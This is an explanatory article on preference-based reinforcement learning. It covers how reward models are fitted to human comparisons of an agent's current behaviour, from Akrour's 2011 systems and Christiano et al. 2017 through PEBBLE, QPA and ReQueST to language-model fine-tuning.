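# Learning rewards from human comparisons of an agent's current behaviour

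## What does an agent learn from comparisons of its own behaviour?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in an environment, when nobody can write a formula for what the agent should achieve. People look at pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and pick the better one. A second program learns from their answers to give behaviour a numerical score, and the agent trains to earn a high score. In the best-known form of the method, the clips show the agent's current behaviour, so each new round of comparisons covers behaviour that earlier answers helped to produce. Much of the fine-tuning of large language models works the same way, with written responses in place of clips.

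In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do a backflip, land upright and flip again. They used 900 human comparisons of its behaviour, which took less than an hour to collect. At each time step, the robot's controller receives an observation, such as the angles and speeds of the joints, and sends back an action, the torques to apply. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Training keeps changing the policy, and the current policy is the one the agent has at that moment. A trajectory is a sequence of observations and actions, and a segment is a short clip of one, here about a second and a half long. In a preference query, a person compares two segments and says which is better, and this answer is called a label.

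Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't need human comparisons, because the environment supplies a reward, a number that arrives after each step. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) explains that the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. For a robot that should run forwards, distance covered works well enough as a reward. A backflip is harder to capture in a formula. Rewarding rotation might produce a robot that rolls about on the floor, and each fix to the formula can create another loophole. Yet a person can recognise a backflip on sight, even if they have no way to demonstrate one with a one-legged robot. The reward model supplies the missing reward. It is a network that takes in an observation and an action and returns a score, and the policy trains on those scores as if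 they came from the environment.

A policy's visitation distribution, sometimes called its occupancy measure, is how often the policy reaches each state of the environment and takes each action there. For example, an untrained Hopper policy falls over almost at once, so its trajectories mostly show a robot on the ground, while a policy that has learned to flip spends much of its time upside down in the air. Whenever training changes the policy, it also changes the visitation distribution, and with it the clips that a person could see.

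For a language model, the prompt is the observation and the whole response is the action. The policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible response. A preference query compares two responses to the same prompt. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that in the most prominent applications each segment is then a single step long, so there is no sequence of rewards to add up. The rest of the method is unchanged.

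### From answers to a reward

A label is one bit, "the left one", and the policy needs a number at every step. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Add up the reward model's scores over all the steps of segment A and call the total R(A); do the same for segment B. The model then assumes that the chance of a person preferring A is a logistic function of the difference:

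P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

When the two totals are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches one as A's total rises further above the other. Chess ratings work the same way, in that the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its network until these probabilities agree with the labels. The cross-entropy loss measures how much they disagree. For a single label, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Suppose the current reward model gives one Hopper clip a total reward of 2 and another a total of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the person picks the first clip is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picks the first clip, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if they pick the second.

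The slope of the loss determines how strongly the fitting procedure adjusts the two totals. After the expected answer, it moves them apart with a strength of 0.27, the probability the model gave the other clip. After the unexpected answer, it moves them together with a strength of 0.73, nearly three times as much. Each total is a plain sum over steps, so the adjustment applies equally to every step of both clips. A single label therefore contains no information about which moment of the winning clip made it better. That emerges only over many comparisons, as take-offs and landings appear in winning clips more often than other moments do.

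Only the difference between the totals 2 and 1 matters in this calculation. Totals of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction of 0.73 and the same loss, so the two pairs cannot be told apart from any number of labels. Knox and colleagues show when this is harmless and when it causes problems. If both segments have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward at every step raises both totals equally, so their difference stays the same. The constant doesn't change the best policy either, provided that every trajectory runs for the same time. But suppose a task ends when the agent reaches a goal, and the agent loses one point per step until then. Adding two points to every step would leave the labels unchanged, but the best policy would now avoid the goal for ever, because each step would earn a point. The same problem would arise in Hopper if its episodes ended with a fall. Depending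 on the constant, the reward would favour either staying up or falling early. Christiano and colleagues removed episodes of varying length from their tasks for a related reason, which is that ending an episode when the robot falls already reveals part of the task.

Multiplying the reward is different because it changes how consistently the person is predicted to answer. With doubled totals of 4 and 2, the predicted probability of choosing the first clip is 0.88, and labels can provide evidence for or against that prediction. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that either wins a prize or loses 10, at even odds. The gamble is the better choice if the prize is 11 and the worse one if it is 9. A person who always prefers the clip with the higher total will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their answers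 will be the same. The labels show how large the gaps between totals are only if the person is sometimes inconsistent, and more often so when the totals are close.

In language models, the missing constant can differ from prompt to prompt. People compare responses to the same prompt, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that these comparisons supervise only the reward differences within a prompt. A score of 3 for an answer about tax and a score of 1 for a poem therefore do not show that the answer was better than the poem. More generally, *ResponseRank* (2025) states that the Bradley-Terry model can recover the values of a fixed set of items, up to one shared constant, if chains of comparisons connect every item with every other. A neural network reward model can also generalise between items with similar features, but where no similar comparison links two kinds of behaviour,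 the labels still do not determine which should score higher.

The agent learns a scale that ranks the behaviours in the queries roughly as people did, not an absolute measure of a good backflip. This assumes that people judge a clip by its total reward, which Knox and colleagues dispute. For clips unlike any in the queries, the scale is an extrapolation, so what the agent learns depends on which clips people see.

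### Three choices that are easy to run together

The designer of such a system has to choose where the candidate clips come from. The obvious source is the current policy, and a preference query is on-policy if it is about behaviour from that policy or a very recent one. Clips can also come from older policies, since most systems store past trajectories, or from people, who can demonstrate a movement or write a response themselves. A program can also generate behaviour specifically for a query, for instance by running a policy that the agent would never otherwise use.

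An hour of Hopper's movement contains far more pairs of clips than anyone could judge, so the system needs a rule for choosing which ones to show, known as query selection. It can pick pairs at random, or it can use the learner's uncertainty, which is called active selection. The most common form of active selection is ensemble disagreement, in which the system trains several reward models on the labels so far and asks about the pairs on which their predictions vary most.

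The labels may all arrive before the policy trains, as a fixed preference dataset, or keep arriving while it trains.

Papers do not always separate the choice of whose behaviour to use from the choice of which clips to compare. *PB²* (2025), which describes the now standard scheme, distinguishes how queries are generated from how they are selected, and holds that the method's success depends heavily on both. *SENIOR* (2025), a paper on robot learning, lists three existing schemes for "query selection", which are based on disagreement between reward predictions, the spread of the states in the clips, and sampling from the policy's recent experience. The third determines whose behaviour to use, and clips drawn that way could still be chosen at random or by disagreement. A study that changed both the source of the clips and the way they were chosen could not show which change had helped.

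If all the labels are collected before training, none of them can be about the policies that training produces. But collecting labels throughout training doesn't guarantee that they cover current behaviour, since they could all be about old recordings. Active selection is possible in either case, because a learner's uncertainty can be estimated for pairs in a fixed pool as well as for new ones. Christiano and colleagues varied selection and timing separately in their experiments, using random selection in one variant and only early labels in another.

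### The first systems, 2011 and 2012

The loop predates its use with deep networks. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) described a cycle in which a robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks the demonstration against earlier ones, a learning algorithm fits a score to the rankings, and the robot uses the score to search for a new policy to demonstrate. The work was motivated by swarm robotics, where the desired behaviour belongs to the swarm as a whole. The expert therefore cannot write a reward for a single robot or show it what to do, but can still judge which performance is better.

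Their score was a weighted sum of features taken from the robot's log. A clustering algorithm grouped the readings of the robot's eight infrared sensors and two motors into fewer than a thousand typical situations, and a histogram recorded the share of time that a policy spent in each. This histogram is a small visitation distribution, and fitting the score assigned a value to each situation. The weights of the robot's neural network were a poor choice of features, because a tiny change in them can turn the robot left instead of right at an obstacle and alter everything afterwards. In a simulated maze, the method reached the target zone after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 for a search that used the expert's preferences without fitting a score to them. This advantage disappeared when the researchers fitted the score to the network's weights instead.

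The next year, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) added active selection. Many sets of reward weights fit the rankings collected so far. Under some of them, a new demonstration would score higher than the best one to date, and under the others it would score lower. For each candidate demonstration, the algorithm estimates the score of the better of the two, averaged over both groups of weights, and it shows the expert the candidate with the highest average. In two small simulations, one of a car that must rock its way out of a valley and one of scheduling drug doses for a cancer patient, *APRIL* needed about 15 demonstrations to match a method that had started with an expert's own trajectory.

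In both systems the expert judged whole trajectories, though the researchers noted that an expert may like or dislike only part of one. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, also in 2012, instead showed the expert short runs of two policies from the same state, just ten steps long in most of its tasks. Using the same state ensures that neither policy has the advantage of a better starting position, but it requires a simulator that can place the agent in any state. The algorithm synthesised these runs, in the sense above, by keeping a probability distribution over what the expert's target policy might be, drawing two policies from it and running both. It learned all four test problems, including balancing a pole on a cart and riding a simulated bicycle.

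Other researchers at the time asked experts to compare even smaller units, two actions available in the same state. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) explains why trajectories became the more common choice. To compare two actions properly, the expert must know how each will turn out in the long run, whereas a trajectory shows its result.

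None of this work came near a task as complex as the backflip. Wilson and colleagues chose by hand the state features that their policies could use, and the largest policy had 100 parameters. Their method also compared trajectories by geometric distance, which, as Abdelkareem and colleagues note, works only when a few numbers describe the state. Akrour's systems formed clusters from the robot's own log, and the designer set only how fine they should be, though later accounts often say, not quite accurately, that these systems relied on hand-coded features. The number of clusters grows exponentially with the complexity of what the robot senses, so the method could not have handled camera images. The experts were simulated labellers, programs that answered from a known rule such as distance to the goal, so the experiments could not show how the methods would cope with a person's hesitations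 and mistakes. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-made and clustered features with deep networks and put many of the questions to people.

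## How does the training loop work, step by step?

Deep networks made it possible to learn harder tasks, but they needed far more experience than a person could watch. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that announced the work, reports that Hopper went through about 70 hours of simulated movement while it learned the backflip. The person judging its behaviour compared 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips, and so saw at most 45 minutes of that movement, or about one per cent. Christiano and colleagues' training loop uses this small amount of feedback to score everything the agent does.

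### Three processes at once

The system runs three processes in parallel. In the first, the current policy controls the robot or plays the game and trains on the reward model's scores. The second cuts segments from the resulting trajectories, pairs them and sends some of the pairs to a person to label. The third refits the reward model to the labels collected so far.

Acting produces trajectories for querying, querying produces labels for fitting, and fitting produces an updated reward model that goes back to acting.

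The processes run asynchronously, so none waits for another. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query, and a simulator can produce far more movement in that time than the two clips show. If the policy paused for every answer, it would be idle for most of its training.

The reward keeps changing while the policy trains on it, so a movement that scored well earlier may score badly once new labels arrive. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient methods, which use fresh trajectories to update the policy and then discard them, so scores from an outdated reward model soon drop out of the training. For the robots, they used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can move the policy. The agent can explore too little with this method when the reward changes, so they adjusted a bonus that rewards the policy for keeping its actions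 varied.

### Turning answers into a usable reward

Clips from the games lasted 1.7 seconds, slightly longer than those from the robotics tasks. The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. People needed a while to understand the situation in very short clips, but for longer clips their answering time was roughly proportional to clip length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in this proportional range. Single frames worked much worse than clips in the robotics tasks and would have required significantly more comparisons to get the same results.

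People could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". For a pendulum-balancing task, contractors were told to expect many ties, because the pendulum had often fallen in both clips, and many "can't tells", because it had often gone off the side of the screen. The system discards a "can't tell" but counts a tie as half a vote for each clip. In the earlier example, where totals of 2 and 1 gave the first clip a probability of 0.73, a tie would move the totals toward each other with a strength of 0.23, which would fall to zero as they became equal.

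A neural network can memorise a few hundred labels without learning anything general. To guard against this, the system trains an ensemble of three reward models. Each model trains on its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, so some labels appear several times and about 37 per cent do not appear at all. The system then tests each model on the labels missing from its sample. If a model does much worse on these than on its training labels, the system increases a penalty that keeps the network's weights small.

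The policy trains on the average of the three models' outputs. To choose its queries, the system starts with ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and selects those on which the models' outputs differ most, although this rule made the results worse in some tasks.

Before averaging the three models' rewards, the system shifts and rescales each model's rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. The labels cannot determine what constant is added to every reward, so the models' rewards may have different means. A model whose rewards had a wider spread would also dominate the average. Normalising also helps because the policy's learning algorithm is sensitive to the size of the rewards. In the Atari experiments, it allowed the researchers to keep the settings they used for the games' real scores.

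The Bradley-Terry model has a further weakness, which is that it treats mistakes as almost impossible when one clip is far better than the other. In practice, a person who answers with the arrow keys will sometimes press the wrong one, however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which changes the prediction to:

P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B)))) + 0.05

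Suppose clip A's total is 10 points higher and the person picks B by accident. The original formula gives that answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The loss is 10, and the fitting procedure pulls the totals together with a strength of almost 1, the maximum. With the allowance for random answers, the probability cannot fall below 0.05. The loss is then 3 and the pull is less than 0.001, so a single mistake barely affects the scores.

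The reward model needs some labels before its scores are useful for training the policy. In the robotics tasks, 175 of the 700 comparisons showed the behaviour of an untrained policy with random weights, and so did the first 500 comparisons in the Atari games. For Atari, the system also fitted the reward model to these labels before the policy began to learn. Otherwise the policy might have trained on meaningless scores and picked up bad behaviour that later labels could not correct.

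After this start, the rate of labelling fell as training went on. In the robotics tasks it was proportional to 2 / (T + 2), where T is the number of time steps so far, in millions. It had halved after two million steps and fallen to a quarter after six million. Collecting many labels early gives the policy a reasonable reward at the start, and later labels let the reward model adapt as the policy reaches new states. Agents performed poorly in a variant that collected labels only at the beginning. For Atari, the reward model was also fitted to only the latest 3,000 labels, so that old labels would not outweigh new ones.

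### Results with robots and games

To measure how well the loop worked, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that already had a reward function and hid it from the agent, for instance by blacking out the score on the Atari screen. They compared agents trained on human labels with agents trained on the true reward, and with agents trained on labels from a simulated labeller that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

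The eight robotics tasks included balancing a pendulum, reaching for a target, and moving various simulated bodies to the right. On all eight, agents trained with 700 labels did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, though their training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated labels, they did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward is easier to follow because it credits both the behaviour that earns a high reward and the behaviour that usually comes before it. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task.

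The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, for which human labels produced significantly better results than labels generated from the built-in reward. The contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and to consider speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. This apparently gave the agent a useful intermediate goal. The built-in reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. The improvement therefore came partly from the researchers' instructions, since the contractors were applying a stated rule rather than their own idea of good walking.

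The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human labels for each. Simulated labels matched or came close to the true reward in BeamRider and Pong. They never came close in Space Invaders or Breakout, though the agents still improved substantially. In most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often only matched the results from 40 per cent fewer simulated labels. The researchers offer three possible reasons for the shortfall: people made mistakes, different contractors judged by different standards, and contractors worked at uneven rates, which could concentrate the labels on a narrow range of situations.

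In Enduro, a racing game that gives points for overtaking, the agent trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the built-in reward. An agent that drives at random hardly ever passes another car, so it rarely earns points. People tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards passing a car, which gave the agent something to learn from much earlier. In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. The researchers suspect that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to judge. An agent trained on simulated labels eventually scored close to one trained on the built-in reward, which also suggests that the human labels were the problem.

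Each of these human-label results comes from a single training run, while the curves for simulated labels and for the true reward average five runs in robotics and three in Atari. Two runs of the same algorithm can end quite differently because the starting weights and exploration are random, so the advantage on Ant and the failure on Qbert might not recur. The Enduro result is somewhat more convincing because there is a clear reason to expect the built-in reward to fail. The labels for two of the robotics tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, came from one of the researchers rather than from contractors.

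The backflip had no true reward to measure against, so the evidence for it is a video. The researchers gave the 900 labels themselves, using the same settings as in the other experiments. They also spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip by hand, and OpenAI describes the result as much less elegant than the flip trained from comparisons. The researchers also used comparisons to teach a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg, which took 800 labels, and an Enduro car to keep level with the traffic, which took about 1,300.

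### Reusing old experience

Policy gradient methods cope with a changing reward by discarding old experience, so the agent must keep producing more. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead keeps the old experience and updates its rewards. The agent records the state, action, next state and reward for each step in a replay buffer. Its learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains an additional network to estimate the total reward that will follow an action in a given state. This network can learn from any stored step, even if an earlier policy took it, so one simulated step can contribute to many updates.

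Researchers call this kind of algorithm off-policy, a term that describes the experience the policy trains on. An on-policy query concerns the behaviour that people judge, so an off-policy algorithm can still use on-policy queries if the system takes its clips from recent trajectories.

The stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes. If an early reward model gave Hopper 0.8 for leaning backwards and later labels lowered this to 0.1, the old scores of 0.8 in the buffer would keep training the policy to lean back. PEBBLE therefore recalculates the reward of every stored step after each update of the reward model. Lee and colleagues call this relabelling, although it doesn't change people's answers. It needs no new simulation, because the buffer already contains the states and actions that the reward model takes as input.

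PEBBLE also has the agent explore for 10,000 steps without any labels before the first query. An untrained policy moves at random and reaches few different states, so its clips are hard to judge and reveal little about the task. During exploration, the agent earns more reward the further its current state is from the most similar states in the buffer, which drives it towards unfamiliar positions and movements. The first queries can then compare meaningfully different behaviour. The exploration steps stay in the buffer, and the policy learns from them too once a reward model can score them.

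After that, the agent alternates between acting in its environment and querying the labeller. In the Walker task, with a budget of 1,400 labels, the system paused every 20,000 steps to put 140 queries to the labeller, refit the reward models and relabel the buffer. Ten sessions used up the budget within about 200,000 steps. In the 2017 robotics experiments, by comparison, the labelling rate halved only after two million steps.

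Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated walking and running tasks, with a simulated labeller and ten runs of each experiment. With 1,400 labels, it performed as well as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. They also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer policy gradient algorithm, but even with 2,100 labels this version performed worse than its algorithm could with the true reward. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward on six tasks with a robot arm, but these had budgets of 2,500 to 50,000 labels, which would be a lot of work for a person. When the researchers added the components one at a time on a four-legged robot, relabelling improved performance significantly and exploration improved it further.

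They also answered some queries themselves and taught Hopper a backflip with 50 labels, far fewer than the 900 used in 2017. However, both results are video demonstrations, and nobody measured whether the two flips were equally good.

PEBBLE differs from the earlier method in several ways, so its results alone do not show how much reusing experience contributes. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark from largely the same group, made a fairer comparison by giving both methods the exploration phase and the same rule for choosing queries. PEBBLE still did better in most tasks, especially those with a robot arm. The benchmark also tested two techniques from 2017. Reducing the labelling rate over time was not much better than keeping it constant. Allowing answers other than a plain choice helped more on the four-legged robot, where simulated labellers that declared ties, or that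 skipped pairs in which neither clip was any good, trained better agents than one that always picked a winner.

PEBBLE takes its query clips from the replay buffer, where many of the stored trajectories come from policies that the agent no longer uses. If the buffer contains 200,000 steps and only the latest 20,000 come from roughly the current policy, then with random selection about one clip in ten shows recent behaviour, and about one pair in a hundred consists of two recent clips. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that the clips queried in a small navigation task typically fell outside the current policy's visitation distribution, whether chosen at random or by ensemble disagreement. The 2017 method largely avoids this because it takes its queries from the same fresh trajectories that train its policy. For PEBBLE,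 Hu and colleagues proposed taking queries only from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten, while still training the policy on the whole buffer.

PEBBLE is still a common starting point for research on simulated robots. *PRIMT* (2025), which studies feedback from AI models, used PEBBLE as the basis for every method it compared and relabelled the whole buffer. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) lists several methods that build on PEBBLE, including one from 2025 that encourages the agent to explore behaviour it has rarely tried but that is close to its current policy.

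### The loop for language models

In language models, the same cycle runs in batches. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a version run at Google DeepMind with a simulated labeller. The current policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts, and the labeller compares two responses, picked at random, for each prompt. The system uses these 64 labels to adjust the reward model, which then scores the responses. Next, the system adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, using the same prompts and 64 new ones that have no labels. The adjusted policy then writes the next batch of responses. With human labellers the cycle is much slower. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical contract as delivering labels in weekly batches over six weeks, and says developers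 use "on-policy" more loosely, for responses from the current family of models. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chat model in commercial use, describes adding new preference data and training a new reward model in each round. Reward models from earlier rounds predicted only 50 to 60 per cent of the labels in later batches, where guessing would get half right. The cycle can be much faster if nobody has to compare responses. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes releasing a new version of a coding model about every five hours, with rewards inferred from how users interact with the current one.

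## Why ask about what the agent does now?

Reward models go out of date. The developers of the commercial chat model found that their older reward models did little better than guessing on later labels. Later responses may have been closer in quality and so harder to rank, but reward models in general are also reliable only for behaviour similar to their training examples. Training the policy on a reward model's scores changes what the agent does, so the reward model soon has to score behaviour that nobody has judged. Researchers call this change distribution shift.

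The resulting errors do not cancel out, because the policy learns to do whatever scores highest, and a behaviour can score highest because it is good or because the model overrates it. Suppose an agent could try 100 unfamiliar behaviours, all worth 0, and the model's scores for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will average about 2.5. If the agent already has a useful behaviour worth 1, and the model scores it correctly, training will replace it with a worthless one. A wider search makes this worse, since the highest of 1,000 scores averages about 3.2.

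When the reward model scores a behaviour too high, new queries can correct the error because training leads the agent to repeat that behaviour. People soon see it often in the clips they compare, and their labels lower its score. Scores that are too low don't get corrected this way, because the agent learns to avoid those behaviours and they rarely appear in clips.

### An example from Pong

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth, and one scores when the other misses. Suppose every clip shows the agent losing a point, keeping a rally going or scoring. An untrained policy rarely returns the ball, so the early clips contain only lost points and short rallies. If people prefer a rally to a lost point 95 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model fits their answers best when the rally's total reward is higher by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 3. Suppose the reward model gives a lost point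 −2 and a rally 1.

None of these labels involves scoring, but the network still predicts a reward for a winning shot. That prediction depends on the random starting weights and on which familiar clips the shot resembles. A total of 3 would fit the labels as well as a total of 0. If the total is 3, the agent learns to win once it has hit a few winning shots by luck, but if it is 0, the agent gets more reward by returning the ball for ever. Testing the network on held-back labels from the same period would not reveal the problem, because those labels don't involve scoring either.

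A single comparison of scoring with rallying would correct the second model. If the person prefers scoring, the fitting procedure raises the scoring total and lowers the rally total, as strongly as it did after the unexpected answer about Hopper. Many earlier labels keep the rally total about 3 above the lost point's total, but no label keeps the scoring total low, so it rises above the rally total.

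But if the policy never scores, even fresh queries can't produce this comparison. Randomness in the agent's actions can help by occasionally producing a winning shot. If one clip in 200 contains such a shot, 1,000 randomly chosen queries, each comparing two clips, will include about ten of these clips. An agent that can already keep up a rally will hit winning shots by chance more often than one that misses nearly every ball, which is a reason to keep asking as the agent improves.

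Christiano and colleagues saw something very like this in the variant of their system that asked every question at the start of training. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, so the players repeated the same sequence of shots endlessly. The researchers think this happened because the distribution of states the agent visited kept changing, so the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. A simulated labeller answered all 5,500 queries from the game's real score, so human error cannot be the cause. However, the results for each game came from only three runs, so "sometimes" may mean one or two agents.

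The experiment changed two things at once, since labels collected at the start could only be about an untrained policy. It therefore leaves open whether early labels would be enough if the clips showed a wider range of play. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes such a design. The agent first explores without any feedback and tries to cover all the features the reward could depend on. People label the trajectories only after this exploration, all in parallel. In Pong, the agent would have to make winning shots while exploring, before anyone had told it that they were worth making.

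### Clips that lag behind the policy

Labels that people give throughout training can also fail to cover the current policy's behaviour, as when PEBBLE's queries show old behaviour. Hu and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment. In their small navigation task, an agent moved across a square from (1, 1) to a goal at (10, 10), by at most one unit in each direction per step. A simulated labeller compared only eight pairs of five-step clips and preferred the clip that stayed closer to the goal. PEBBLE learned better from recent clips than from older ones chosen either at random or by ensemble disagreement. Eight labels are far too few to describe the whole square, but they can indicate which way to go from the places the agent currently reaches.

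Their full method, QPA (query-policy alignment), makes three changes to PEBBLE. First, its queries are random pairs of clips from a buffer of recent trajectories, which usually holds ten but holds 30 or 60 in the robot-arm tasks. Second, the agent trains on experience taken half from the full replay buffer and half from the recent one. The researchers call this hybrid experience replay, and it gives the learning algorithm more practice on the behaviour for which the reward model has just received labels. Third, QPA cuts 20 pairs of shorter clips out of each labelled pair and gives them all the original pair's label.

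Hu and colleagues tested QPA on six walking, running and standing tasks and three robot-arm tasks. They did five runs of each task and used a simulated labeller. The table gives some of the final results as averages, each followed by its standard deviation. The first three rows show total true reward and the last two show the percentage of successful attempts.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA | Training on the true reward |
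|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
| Four-legged running | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 496 ± 139 | 660 ± 129 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 467 ± 32 | 503 ± 86 |
| Unlocking a door | 2,000 | 74 ± 38 | 80 ± 38 | 100 ± 0 |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58 ± 41 | 65 ± 43 | 92 ± 17 |

The improvement is large for two-legged walking, but for the robot arm it is small compared with the variation between runs, so those tasks add little evidence. The table also cannot show which of the three changes helped. In a more useful experiment for that question, the researchers added only the recent-clip rule to PEBBLE. On three walking and running tasks, the current policy was then much more likely to take the actions shown in the clips, and performance improved considerably. The advantage over PEBBLE also held on a running task when the researchers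 gave 100 labels themselves.

QPA performed worse on the walking and running tasks when 20 or 50 per cent of its queries came from the whole replay buffer. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence against using queries to explore, arguing that a search through the buffer finds high-reward behaviour only by chance. But a replay buffer contains only what the agent has already done, and most of that is worse than what it does now. The result is a good reason not to label old behaviour, though the experiment didn't test whether a few labels on new behaviour would help.

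Keeping five trajectories in the buffer was not always better than keeping ten, possibly because clips from so few trajectories look alike and comparing them provides little information. With 50 trajectories, the advantage in four-legged running disappeared.

Hu and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to concentrate labels near the current policy. PEBBLE's learning algorithm improves the policy by using its estimates of future reward, known as value estimates. Let ε be the reward model's average error per step over the current visitation distribution, and let α be the average error that the algorithm adds when it predicts future totals from those rewards. The average error of the value estimates is then at most:

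ε / (1 − γ) + α

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, as in the experiments, an average reward error of 0.01 could grow to an error of 1 in the value estimates. Errors on behaviour outside the current visitation distribution do not appear in the formula, so labels that correct them do not tighten the bound.

The bound covers only how accurately the system evaluates its current policy, though, and improving a policy requires comparing the actions the agent takes with ones it doesn't take. In the Pong example, the bound would be zero if the reward model scored rallies perfectly and the value estimates were exact, but the agent would still never win a point.

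Later work keeps the emphasis on current behaviour but tries to limit this side effect. A clip's age is only a rough guide to whether it shows current behaviour, since a policy can change quickly or return to earlier behaviour. In *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) select clips by how likely the current policy is to produce them. They warn that this alone can make the guidance too local, with the reward model overfitting to the earliest labels and the system overestimating the value of some behaviour. Their method, PoLiCER, therefore occasionally resets both the reward model and the network that estimates values, using that network's outputs to decide when. They report that the combination consistently outperformed existing methods on locomotion and robot-arm tasks.

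Zhu, Liu and colleagues instead widen the range of behaviour slightly in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They found that reward models were reliable on familiar trajectories but failed on new ones, and that failures close to the current policy were the most harmful because they misdirected the policy's next updates. Their agent seeks out behaviour near its current policy that is rare in the data, and the queries mix familiar and unfamiliar clips. *SENIOR* also guides exploration, favouring states that people seem to prefer but the agent rarely visits.

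### Behaviour that the agent has never tried

Small changes to the current policy won't reveal dangers far from where the agent already goes. If every query shows real behaviour, a household robot has to fall down the stairs before anyone can label the fall as bad. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoid this by asking people about behaviour that no agent has carried out. Their method, ReQueST, first uses trajectories from random exploration to train a model of the environment, which predicts what each action will lead to. An optimisation procedure then uses this model to compose imaginary trajectories, which people judge before the agent is trained.

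ReQueST composes four kinds of trajectory:

- Some are as uncertain as possible, meaning that several reward models disagree about them.
- Some have the highest predicted reward, so that people can catch behaviour the reward model overrates.
- Some have the lowest predicted reward, which provides examples of unsafe behaviour.
- Some are as different as possible from everything people have labelled so far.

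In each case, the procedure maximises J + λ log p, where J measures the desired quality, such as disagreement, and p is the probability of the trajectory under the environment model. A high λ keeps the trajectory realistic, while a low λ allows stranger behaviour that may be more informative. People label each step as good, unsafe or neutral instead of comparing two clips, though Reddy and colleagues say comparisons could also work.

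One test of ReQueST used a square map with a goal and a trap. During training, the agent started in the lower left corner, far from the trap. In the test, it started in the opposite corner, with the trap between it and the goal. One baseline asked about the behaviour of an agent trained on the current reward model, much as the 2017 system does. That agent had no reason to go near the trap, so its reward model recognised none of the unsafe states, and it failed 75 per cent of the time in the test. ReQueST's reward model recognised all of them, and its agent never entered the trap.

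The same experiment shows how an imaginary trajectory can expose an overrated behaviour. The reward model started from a few demonstrations in which the agent moved up and to the right to reach the goal, and it extrapolated that continuing past the goal in the same direction would be even better. The trajectories with the highest predicted reward therefore went to the upper right corner, where the simulated user labelled them neutral. These labels corrected the error before any agent had acted on it. If the queries had been about real behaviour, an agent would first have had to learn to move past the goal and then do so.

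Reddy and colleagues designed this map as a sanity check, and it favours their method because they wrote the environment model by hand and each query could place the agent anywhere on the map in one jump. A car-racing game was a harder test, because the system had to learn its environment model from images. ReQueST again did better than the baselines, whose clips seldom showed the car leaving the road. Removing the queries with the lowest predicted reward reduced its performance most. However, freely composed trajectories were incomprehensible in this game, so the researchers had to start each one from a real state and keep it plausible under the environment model. All the users in these experiments were simulated, so nobody tested whether people could judge the imagined driving.

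*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) later applied the idea to comparisons. The agent plans by simulating many possible sequences of actions in a learned model of its environment, and people compare these simulated plans. The comparisons include plans that the agent rejected, because the final candidates are often too similar for a person to rank reliably.

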